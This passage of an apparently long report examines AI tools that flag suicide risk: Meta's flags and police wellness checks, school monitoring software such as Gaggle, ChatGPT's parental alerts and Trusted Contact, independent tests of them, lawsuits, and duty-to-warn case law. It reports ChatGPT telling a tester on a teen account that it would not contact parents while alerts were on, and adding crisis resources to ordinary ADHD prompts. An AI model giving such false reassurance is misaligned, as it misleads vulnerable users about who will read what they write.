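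Marks's worst examples from the United States are of police killing people they had come to help. In 2014 Dallas police shot Jason Harrison, who had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, after his mother asked them to take him to hospital. In 2018 an officer near Kansas City shot dead John Albers, a high school student, after a caller told police that Albers had threatened suicide on a video call. The same year police entered the home of Chelsea Manning, a former army intelligence analyst, with guns drawn after people saw her tweets. She seems not to have been there, and Marks reports no injury.

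None of these visits began with a flag from Facebook's software. Police in Ohio, responding to a Facebook warning, told a woman who denied being suicidal that they would take her to hospital by force if she refused to go, but press reports of that case date from 2014, before the software existed. These examples show how badly a wellness check can go, but neither they nor Toomey's recollection that he knew of no dangerous escalation in his time with the Cornell police can show how often one goes badly. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that little is known even about what Facebook means by a wellness check.

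### The data that would settle the argument

Meta knows whom it flagged, and the emergency services know what they found. Comparing harm with benefit would mean joining these records:

| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How many referrals are right? | What responders found at each address | Police and ambulance services |
| Whom does the system miss? | Whether Meta had flagged the accounts of people who died by suicide | Meta and coroners |
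| What harm do visits do? | Injuries, arrests, forced admissions and prosecutions after each visit | Police, courts and hospitals |
| Do visits prevent suicide? | Attempts and deaths over the next year, with a comparison group | Hospitals and death registries, but nobody has a comparison group |

Meta could start by publishing figures it already has, such as the share of software flags that reviewers confirm, for each country and language. It does not publish error rates for Indian languages, although its engineers wrote in 2018 that some languages had much less training data than others.

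The hardest part is finding a comparison group, because no ethics board would let a company ignore a random half of the people who seem about to die. But researchers could compare different kinds of help. The Uttar Pradesh police are discussing an arrangement with UNICEF for counsellors who would speak to people by phone. If districts got the counsellors at different times and in random order, as the clinics in Simon's current trial got their model, researchers could compare them with the districts still waiting to see whether a counsellor after the police visit reduces later suicide attempts. Meta could introduce emergency calls about Meta AI conversations in the same staggered way, since no country has them yet.

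## School software that watches what pupils type

Meta's software looks for distress in what people post, while many American schools use software that also picks up what pupils search for, write in private documents or delete before sending. Products such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert scan school-provided laptops and accounts for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence. About 1,500 school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million pupils, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (AP).

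### What sets off an alert

GoGuardian first searched for keywords, which produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, and then added AI to cut them down, as Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reported. Gaggle also uses machine learning, and an alert goes through four steps:

1. An algorithm scans what pupils write or search for on a school device at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log in to a school account.
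2. When it finds something worrying, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle.
3. Gaggle sorts the item into one of three levels. It records swearing and other minor offences without alerting anyone. A mention of suicide with no sign of immediate danger is "questionable content", and the school gets a non-urgent message. For an apparent emergency, Gaggle phones, texts and emails the school's administrators at once.
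4. If nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

GoGuardian Beacon ranks its alerts by urgency. Districts with Beacon often rely on local police to check on pupils outside school hours, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 school monitoring companies. Twelve monitor pupils around the clock wherever they are, and two say they contact the police when needed after hours. The paper counts six companies with human reviewers. It lists Gaggle among those without any, but the AP and a school district that used Gaggle both contradict this, so the websites are an imperfect guide.

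Like Facebook's score, an alert describes a piece of writing rather than making a forecast about the writer. But four of the 14 companies also give each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score, which school staff can view by class or year group.

### How many alerts are false

The best count of false alarms comes from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), which analysed records the AP had requested from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district alerts about more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms. Officials called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity, and the pupils' backup copies showed that the flags were wrong. Another pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle had flagged her for editing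 a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

On these figures, roughly one alert in three concerned something real. That is a far better rate than hospital models achieve when predicting suicide, but the two rates measure different things. The Lawrence figure covers drugs, bullying and nudity as well as suicide, and it is based on how officials judged the text, not on what later happened to the pupil. It also leaves out any pupils in danger whom Gaggle missed.

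The district says its previous system was much worse. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that in the first weeks the two systems ran side by side, the old keyword filter made 546,572 detections and Gaggle sent 188 alerts, nine of them urgent. Staff had still expected fewer, and the superintendent apologised to them for the messages they were getting outside working hours.

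The AP's reporting gives less complete figures for three other districts that use Gaggle:

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | About 2,200 pupils, 10% of enrolment | Many false alarms, but no count |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Nearly 1,000, including 281 for suicide | No count |
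| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospital cases |

In Vancouver, one pupil in ten triggered an alert within a year. Polk County, which has more than 100,000 pupils, reported about 125 alerts a year, or about one for every 800 pupils. Differences in how troubled the pupils are can't account for an 80-fold gap. The districts probably chose different settings, and the Polk figure came from school safety officers, who may have counted only the alerts that reached them.

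Schools rarely have better information, because the companies don't publish their false alarm rates. In 2024 William Budington asked the Lawrence district for any audit of Gaggle's accuracy or bias. The district had none, according to the correspondence in Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*. It passed the request to Gaggle, which declined to answer fully because a full answer might disclose intellectual property.

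### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025. They argue that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by searching pupils' emails, documents and creative work without suspecting anyone in particular. They also rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. The complaint describes the seizure of art and journalism pupils' work, according to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School newspaper.

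The district denies breaking the law and says the software protects pupils. In the summer of 2025, the district let its $162,000 contract with Gaggle end (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*) and moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change.

When pupil journalists asked for records about the switch, the district took three months to reply and then quoted a fee of $12,815, according to The Budget (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge, Kathryn Vratil, ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law. She later ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal fees (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The wider case, which those rulings did not decide, is due for a jury trial in January 2027.

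An Arizona lawsuit concerns how far a school's authority extends into a pupil's home. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a boy at Marana High School who was drafting an email to a teacher on his school laptop. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned within the hour, and the school suspended him. His family sued, and the case is before a state court. Dunn thinks the boy has a strong case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that schools have very limited power to punish what pupils say off campus.

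The Arizona case is about a threat, but the same software also looks for suicidal thoughts. If a pupil types a sentence about wanting to die, then decides not to tell anyone and deletes it, the school may still find out.

### Arrest, hospital and exposure

In August 2023 a 13-year-old in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat linked to her school email. Her school used Gaggle, and a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Officers arrested her that morning. Her mother told the AP that they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

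Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product, which is meant to help staff step in before the police have to. He describes its purpose fairly, but Gaggle can't control what a school or state does with an alert.

The Polk County cases are closer to psychiatric prediction. The 72 involuntary cases, about one alert in seven, came under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health examination of someone who may be dangerous to themselves or others. Some of these examinations may have prevented a death, but the district has published nothing showing how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

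Alerts can also reveal a pupil's sexuality or gender identity. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents that Gaggle had flagged, some of which had potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family.

Gaggle announced in early 2023 that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Alerts can still out pupils, because those who write about distress often explain its cause, and the Durham alert was for self-harm. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 18% of LGBTQ+ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, The Pitch reports. The figure is hard to interpret because many pupils may have been describing the same case.

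### Pupils found in time

Tracy Clements, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, had no interest in the software when her district was offered a trial. Within weeks it alerted her to a search that suggested a pupil was planning suicide. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the pupil's home and arrived in time to get help. "I just cried the whole way home," she told The Beacon, a Missouri news outlet, in an article republished by The Pitch. She says the software finds pupils who hide their distress well, and does so before their behaviour changes.

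A counsellor in Vancouver who gets three or four alerts a month said families often don't know their child is struggling. Near Seattle, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to staff.

These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes reach a child in danger. The evidence for the companies' claims about the total effect is much weaker. GoGuardian credits its software with Neosho's fall from an average of two pupil suicides a year to none in four years. If the underlying rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of four years without a death would be about 1 in 3,000, so something probably changed. But the district had looked for help after an unusually bad run, which would probably have eased anyway. Clements, who doesn't give the software full credit, had also already built a community task force on mental health.

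GoGuardian also says counties using its product have 26% lower youth suicide rates. Those counties may differ from others in income or access to care, and the claim does not include their rates before they bought the product.

Gaggle's figures are hard to believe. According to the digital rights group EFF, Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. Over six years and 6 million pupils, that is 16 lives per 100,000 pupils a year, more than the suicide rate of the whole American population, including adults (14.4 per 100,000). Gaggle also sent the Lawrence district a survey in which school staff estimated that monitoring had prevented one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years, which is about 17 times the national suicide rate. Like the police in Uttar Pradesh, the staff were probably counting every worrying case they dealt with as a death prevented.

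Researchers have found little evidence on whether this software helps pupils. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and no study that had comprehensively examined the effect on suicide prevention. They still thought the tools potentially useful, according to K-12 Dive, and advised schools to tell families about them. In 2025 O'Daffer and colleagues also reported a lack of research on whether the products help pupils. An earlier study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used alerts from the company Bark to link what pupils did online with later suicidal behaviour, but it didn't test whether the alerts helped anyone.

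Any benefit also depends on who responds to the alerts. Boudreaux told the AP that sending more of them won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's latest Gaggle contract costs $328,036 for three years, roughly the price of one more counsellor. The software might be the better purchase for a district whose counsellors have time to spare, but other districts would probably do better to hire the counsellor.

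### Who can refuse

American privacy law lets schools share identifiable pupil records with contractors who do a school's work, so a district can start monitoring without asking parents. Where schools do ask, families often have little choice. Neosho parents agreed to monitoring by signing the form for the school laptop. Marana pupils can turn down the laptop but must open a school Google account, which the district scans. In Owasso, the district refused Tim Reiland's request to let his daughter bring her own computer.

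Most of these schemes give notice but no choice, and in Durham pupils did not even get notice. A teacher there promised a pupil that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, but Gaggle then alerted school officials to what the pupil had written. A former pupil said that neither the class nor the teacher had known about the software.

Kansas law requires schools to get a parent's consent before evaluating a child's mental health. The Lawrence district could scan a child's writing without asking anyone and find a mention of suicide, but it would then have to reach the parents before its mental health staff could do much about it.

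Parents can reasonably decide for a seven-year-old, but their consent is a poor substitute for a 16-year-old's, because a teenager and their parents may want different things. The teenager may be writing about the parents, and the Vancouver counsellor said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Chatbot companies that alert parents to a teenager's conversations face the same difficulty. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 42% of parents wanted to be able to opt their child out of AI used for safety.

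Patterson replies that a school is liable if it ignores a threat on its own computers, so pupils who want to express themselves freely should do it elsewhere. That works for pupils who have their own laptops, but poorer pupils often have only the school's, so they are watched more closely, as O'Daffer and colleagues point out.

O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that monitoring outside school hours could be opt-in. Letting older pupils choose would give them some privacy at home while schools still monitored them during the day. But it could miss pupils like the one Clements reached, who was at home. The EU is stricter about a related technology and bans some AI systems that infer emotions in schools.

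### Whether pupils stop writing

When Reiland's daughter Zoe learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor who found the alerts useful also said that pupils find a way round them once they know they exist.

Clements values the software because "kids are more honest with Google" than with adults. That honesty probably depends on pupils not knowing, or forgetting, that the school can read their searches. A school that explains the monitoring may therefore catch fewer of these searches, but keeping quiet about it risks what happened in Durham. Monitoring doesn't silence everyone, though, since the pupil near Seattle used Gaggle to ask for help.

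Nobody knows how many pupils stop writing about their feelings because of the monitoring. A fall in alerts wouldn't answer the question, because pupils might be doing better or might have moved to their phones. Pupils have reason to fear more than embarrassment, because the software that looks for suicidal thoughts also led to the arrest in Tennessee. A pupil deciding whether to write about despair has to guess whether a counsellor or a police officer will respond.

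Most staff in the Durham pilot found Gaggle helpful, but the school board voted to stop using it in 2023 because it decided the software was not worth the risk of outing pupils or damaging their trust in adults.

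## ChatGPT, parents' alerts and the trusted contact

Teenagers who stop writing about despair on a school laptop may write about it to a chatbot instead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claims more than a billion weekly users, and its software scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. Facebook's alerts can bring the police to people who never asked for help, whereas OpenAI alerts a parent or friend, and only if one is already connected to the user's account.

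### More than a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users in any given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people.

OpenAI's estimate dates from October 2025 and covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people who hint at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change substantially, because such conversations are rare and small differences in measurement have a large effect on the number.

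The company acknowledged the same base-rate problem that affects hospital models. To catch a useful share of these conversations, it has to accept some false positives. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the 1.35 million people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million wrongly. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, more than four in ten flags would still be wrong.

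A ChatGPT flag, like a Facebook one, describes what someone wrote, so a false positive is a person whose conversation showed no real suicidal intent, such as a novelist working on a scene.

### How a conversation reaches a reviewer

ChatGPT's own replies are the first safeguard. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to suggest a helpline. These replies alert nobody outside the conversation. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that this training can become less effective in long conversations.

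Separate software watches for conversations that might need a person's attention. For an adult who has named a "trusted contact", OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
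3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message.

The second step is unusual among the programmes that flag people, because the user learns about the flag before anyone else does and can speak to the contact first. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes no such warning for a teenager whose parent is about to get an alert.

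OpenAI has not said how many conversations its reviewers read. If they spent five minutes on each of 1.35 million users, the work would take about 2,800 full-time staff. They presumably read far fewer, since most users have no parent or contact to notify and most flags will not look serious. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, child-safety campaigner Josh Golin asked how many conversations are reviewed, how many reviewers there are and how long they spend on each case. He doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to do the job thoroughly.

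### Who sets up each alert and who receives it

OpenAI can notify someone outside the conversation in three ways. Meta added alerts for its chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*).

| | Who sets it up | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alerts to parents (September 2025) | A parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts | The linked parent | The type of concern, but not the conversation |
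| ChatGPT Trusted Contact (May 2026) | An adult user, whose contact must accept within a week | One adult whom the user chose | That suicide came up in a worrying way, but not the conversation |
| ChatGPT referral to police | OpenAI alone | The police | OpenAI's policy does not specify |
| Meta AI alerts to parents (July 2026) | Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools | Those parents | That the teenager discussed suicide or self-harm, with advice on raising it, but not the exact message |

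ChatGPT's alerts to parents cover serious self-harm concerns and, since September 2026, signs of disordered eating. OpenAI also tells parents if it closes a teenager's account over violent conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

OpenAI and Meta both say they would rather send a false alarm than miss a child in danger. A person at Meta reviews every flagged chat, and Meta notifies the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alarms would be mistaken but that it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

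OpenAI refers cases to the police when other people are in danger. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) again gives only an imminent and credible risk of harm to others as grounds for referral.

There are two possible exceptions. First, when OpenAI introduced parental controls, it was still working out when to call emergency services if a teenager was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Second, the police can ask for a user's data. OpenAI's worldwide policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows it to disclose data in an emergency involving a danger of death, and the person in danger could be the user.

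Meta plans to alert emergency services about adults as well as teenagers, whether or not they have named a trusted contact. This could get help to a person in immediate danger whom OpenAI would only refer to a helpline, but it would also expose people to the risks of a wellness check because of what they said in a private conversation.

### Testing the alerts with invented teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, published a test of these protections on 7 October 2026. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August. The nonprofit's research arm put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT, about half of them before the launch. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off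 ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

To test the alerts, the researchers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. Testers then played four teenagers in crisis, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from early on. The researchers also counted the alerts that arrived while they ran their main set of prompts over several weeks.

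| | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists said needed a crisis resource | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour | Not counted | None |
| One 13-year-old's account, before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2, after three hours and three days |
| One 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2, each within an hour of testing that topic |

The researchers concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. They also found that the alerts omitted the time of the conversation, and that OpenAI did not repeat them when later conversations covered the same subjects.

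Press reports, such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), concentrated on the last row. Neither two in 450 nor two in 251 is the system's sensitivity, because nobody decided in advance how many alerts a good system should have sent. The 251 prompts covered many conditions, including psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, and one alert can cover many messages from the same teenager.

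The two alerts after the launch arrived quickly. In a test the previous November, Common Sense Media had waited a day or more for alerts, Engadget reports.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's main complaint is that the researchers did not wait for parents' accounts to be linked to teenagers' accounts, which it says can take several hours because it first checks that it has the right adult. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

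The delay weakens the institute's theory about account history. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had probably been linked for weeks too, so either the history or the time since linking could explain why the new accounts produced none. The accounts linked for more than three hours are the best evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute does not say how many there were or which characters they belonged to.

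The institute worries most about a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time, but it didn't test that case. Researchers could test it by linking accounts, using them for schoolwork for a few weeks and only then starting a crisis conversation. The results would distinguish between the two explanations.

OpenAI also disputes the findings on helplines. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that its larger-scale data show an increase in helpline information displayed to users under 18. This increase does not necessarily contradict the tests, because it might come from more teenagers using ChatGPT or from helplines shown to teenagers who did not need them.

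Parents' alerts also depend on the teenager having a teen account. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen version. OpenAI says its age estimate can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon, but a teenager in crisis may need help sooner than that. A parent must also be linked to the account, and many families will never do this.

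The institute receives money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it tests. Common Sense Media had called the original parental controls a "good starting point" when they launched. Neither fact suggests hostility to OpenAI.

### Missed crises and needless referrals

The institute tested ChatGPT's replies more systematically than its alerts. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch.

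| Share of the 201 replies that: | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a helpline, named professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the prompts that needed a referral. It did better on suicide and self-harm, naming a helpline in 77% of replies, down from 88% before the launch. The model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen features did not necessarily cause the declines.

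ChatGPT also offered crisis resources when they weren't needed. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed one, but ChatGPT offered one in 27 of them. The institute warns that teenagers may stop reading such advice if they see it too often. These 30 prompts are only some of the 189 that needed no referral, so the result doesn't give an overall false positive rate.

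An unnecessary helpline number does a teenager little harm, but an unnecessary alert to a parent can do much more, and even a correct alert can be harmful. One of the invented teenagers, a 14-year-old called Amara, lives with an abusive father who, testers wrote, would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure, but a reviewer who read Amara's messages might have had good reason not to write to her father. She would still need help from someone. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring letting teenagers name an emergency contact, with parental oversight, but the trusted contact is only for adults.

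ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact the parents, even though parental alerts were turned on. This was misleading because OpenAI can send alerts even if the chatbot itself does not. A teenager who confides after such a reassurance has not meaningfully agreed to the alert, much like the Durham pupil whose teacher promised that an assignment would be confidential.

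A more accurate answer would make some teenagers say less or switch to an account that isn't linked to a parent. That is a drawback, but a promise OpenAI may break is a poor way to avoid it.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that she had left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington, spent a summer travelling, and was looking for work that autumn. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says that nobody, including Sophie's closest friend and her therapist, knew how serious it was.

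Rottenberg had been writing to ChatGPT for months, using it as a therapist called Harry. Her family learned about it months after her death, when a friend asked to see her laptop. Reiley has shared the nearly 1,800-page record with NPR.

ChatGPT did recommend the American crisis line, 988, but it did not connect Rottenberg to someone trained to assess the risk and arrange care. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs such a connection. It is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988.

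Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. On that view, the failure began well before any emergency, and ChatGPT should have been encouraging her to confide in the people around her. The family chose not to sue. Reiley has instead told the story publicly and is pressing AI companies to change.

The hospital models in the other cases are used to infer what patients keep to themselves. This woman had written such things down at length, but no one who could help had read them. An alert might have changed that, although nobody can know whether it would have saved her. Neither the parents' alerts nor Trusted Contact existed at the time, and at 29 she could have used only Trusted Contact.

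### Naming someone in advance

Trusted Contact addresses several objections to unrequested outreach. Users choose who would be alerted, can pick a friend instead of a relative, and are told of a possible alert before it is sent. The contact has agreed to the role and doesn't receive a transcript. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her support groups wanted to choose someone in advance, "while they were thinking clearly".

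The feature works only for people who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a colleague of the reporter opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work with voice, and reported "good adoption" without giving a number.

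OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. The person is least able to follow the steps at that moment, and the contact has to accept before any alert can go out. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She was unsure whether a chatbot could get them past that belief.

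Many patients in Gregory Simon's outreach trial never answered his direct invitations. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had not received any invitation about Trusted Contact, so an even larger share of ChatGPT users probably has no trusted contact.

Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The company could ask for a contact at sign-up, as clinics do with new patients, and make "no one" an easy answer. Some users would name a partner they later left, so OpenAI would need to ask again from time to time.

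Even then, a user who names a contact consents only to the last step, the alert to that person, and has no say over whether software scans the conversation. People who hide their distress from everyone they know, as Rottenberg largely did, may well name no one. Companies can then either respect that answer or override it by calling the emergency services, and OpenAI and Meta are choosing differently.

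### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The first paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. According to Top Class Actions (2026), the state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading parents about the risks to children, and alleges that ChatGPT encourages emotional dependence by acting as a friend or confidant.

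Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also claim that OpenAI misled parents and failed to protect minors (The News International, *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

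These are mainly consumer protection cases, so much depends on how far OpenAI's product differed from what the company told families. They do not settle whether a company has a legal duty to warn anyone about a user in danger. The alerts matter to the suits as a promise to parents. The institute's tests, published a week before the eight states sued, suggest that parents may expect more than they get.

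OpenAI could narrow that gap by making the alerts work better or by promising less. It already tells parents on its help page that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. A clearer warning would make the company's claims more accurate, but it would not help the alerts reach more parents whose children are in danger.

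## When a score creates a duty to warn

The states' lawsuits do not settle whether a company must warn anyone about a user in danger. An American court deciding that question would probably start from a ruling about psychotherapists that followed a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California.

### Tarasoff and the threat to someone else

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists agreed that Poddar needed observation in a mental hospital, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Harvey Powelson, who ran the psychiatry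 department, then ordered staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no steps to confine Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers, unless they have a special relationship with that person or with someone at risk. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The parents of a woman killed by a patient had brought the lawsuit, and the judges had to take their account as true at that stage.

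Depending on the case, a therapist's duty to protect may require warning the victim or someone likely to pass the warning on, telling the police, or doing something else. Moore had told the police, but the court still let the parents pursue their claim because the therapists knew that Poddar was free and had not warned the victim. The court did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent. It said that therapists should disclose no more than necessary, and that a wrong prediction does not prove negligence.

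The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably. The majority accepted that prediction was difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It stressed that a warning harms a patient far less than detention does. The year before, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender.

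Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. Holding them liable for what they should have predicted, he wrote, would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice Clark, dissenting, thought patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, so the new duty would increase violence. He cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A Supreme Court decision forced the state to move them to such hospitals, and within a year only seven had committed or threatened acts serious enough to send them back. The majority considered his fears about treatment speculative.

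### Bellah and the threat to the patient

Tammy Bellah died by suicide in April 1973 while her parents were spending the academic year in New Jersey. Her psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson, had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and recorded this in his notes. Her parents sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to warn them.

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the California Court of Appeal said that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take suitable preventive steps, even if the patient is not in hospital. But it found that Greenson had no duty to tell his patient's parents. The judges read *Tarasoff* as covering danger to other people, and thought that requiring psychiatrists to report signs of suicidal feelings could well inhibit treatment. The parents lost the whole case because they had sued too late. According to LexPlug's *Bellah v.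 Greenson*, the time limit ran from their daughter's death.

The distinction can look odd, since a life is at stake in both cases and Tammy's parents might have come home if warned. The best defence of it is that a suicidal patient who stops confiding in a psychiatrist loses the treatment that protects her. In *Tarasoff* the burden of disclosure fell on the patient and the benefit went to someone else, but a suicidal patient bears both the burden and the risk that disclosure will backfire.

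### How the duty varies

Fifty years of lawsuits and lobbying have produced rules that differ by state. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to and four that have no rule. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, listed six states without a rule, including Kansas and Maine.

*Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that some statutes apply to imminent danger and others to serious danger, and that some require a threat against an identifiable victim. A score predicting violence over the next year might meet a "serious" test but fail an "imminent" one. Since 2013 California has required only that therapists protect the victim. Warning the victim and the police gives a therapist immunity, but a therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can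 take another reasonable step instead, according to *No duty to warn in California* (2014).

Clinicians' fear of liability seems larger than the record justifies. The 2006 survey found 70 appeal cases since 1985, and plaintiffs had won verdicts in only six. Laws that required clinicians to warn seemed to protect them better than laws that only permitted it, perhaps because a clear requirement leaves less to argue about. Clinicians can also be held liable for warning, as one psychiatrist was for breach of confidentiality.

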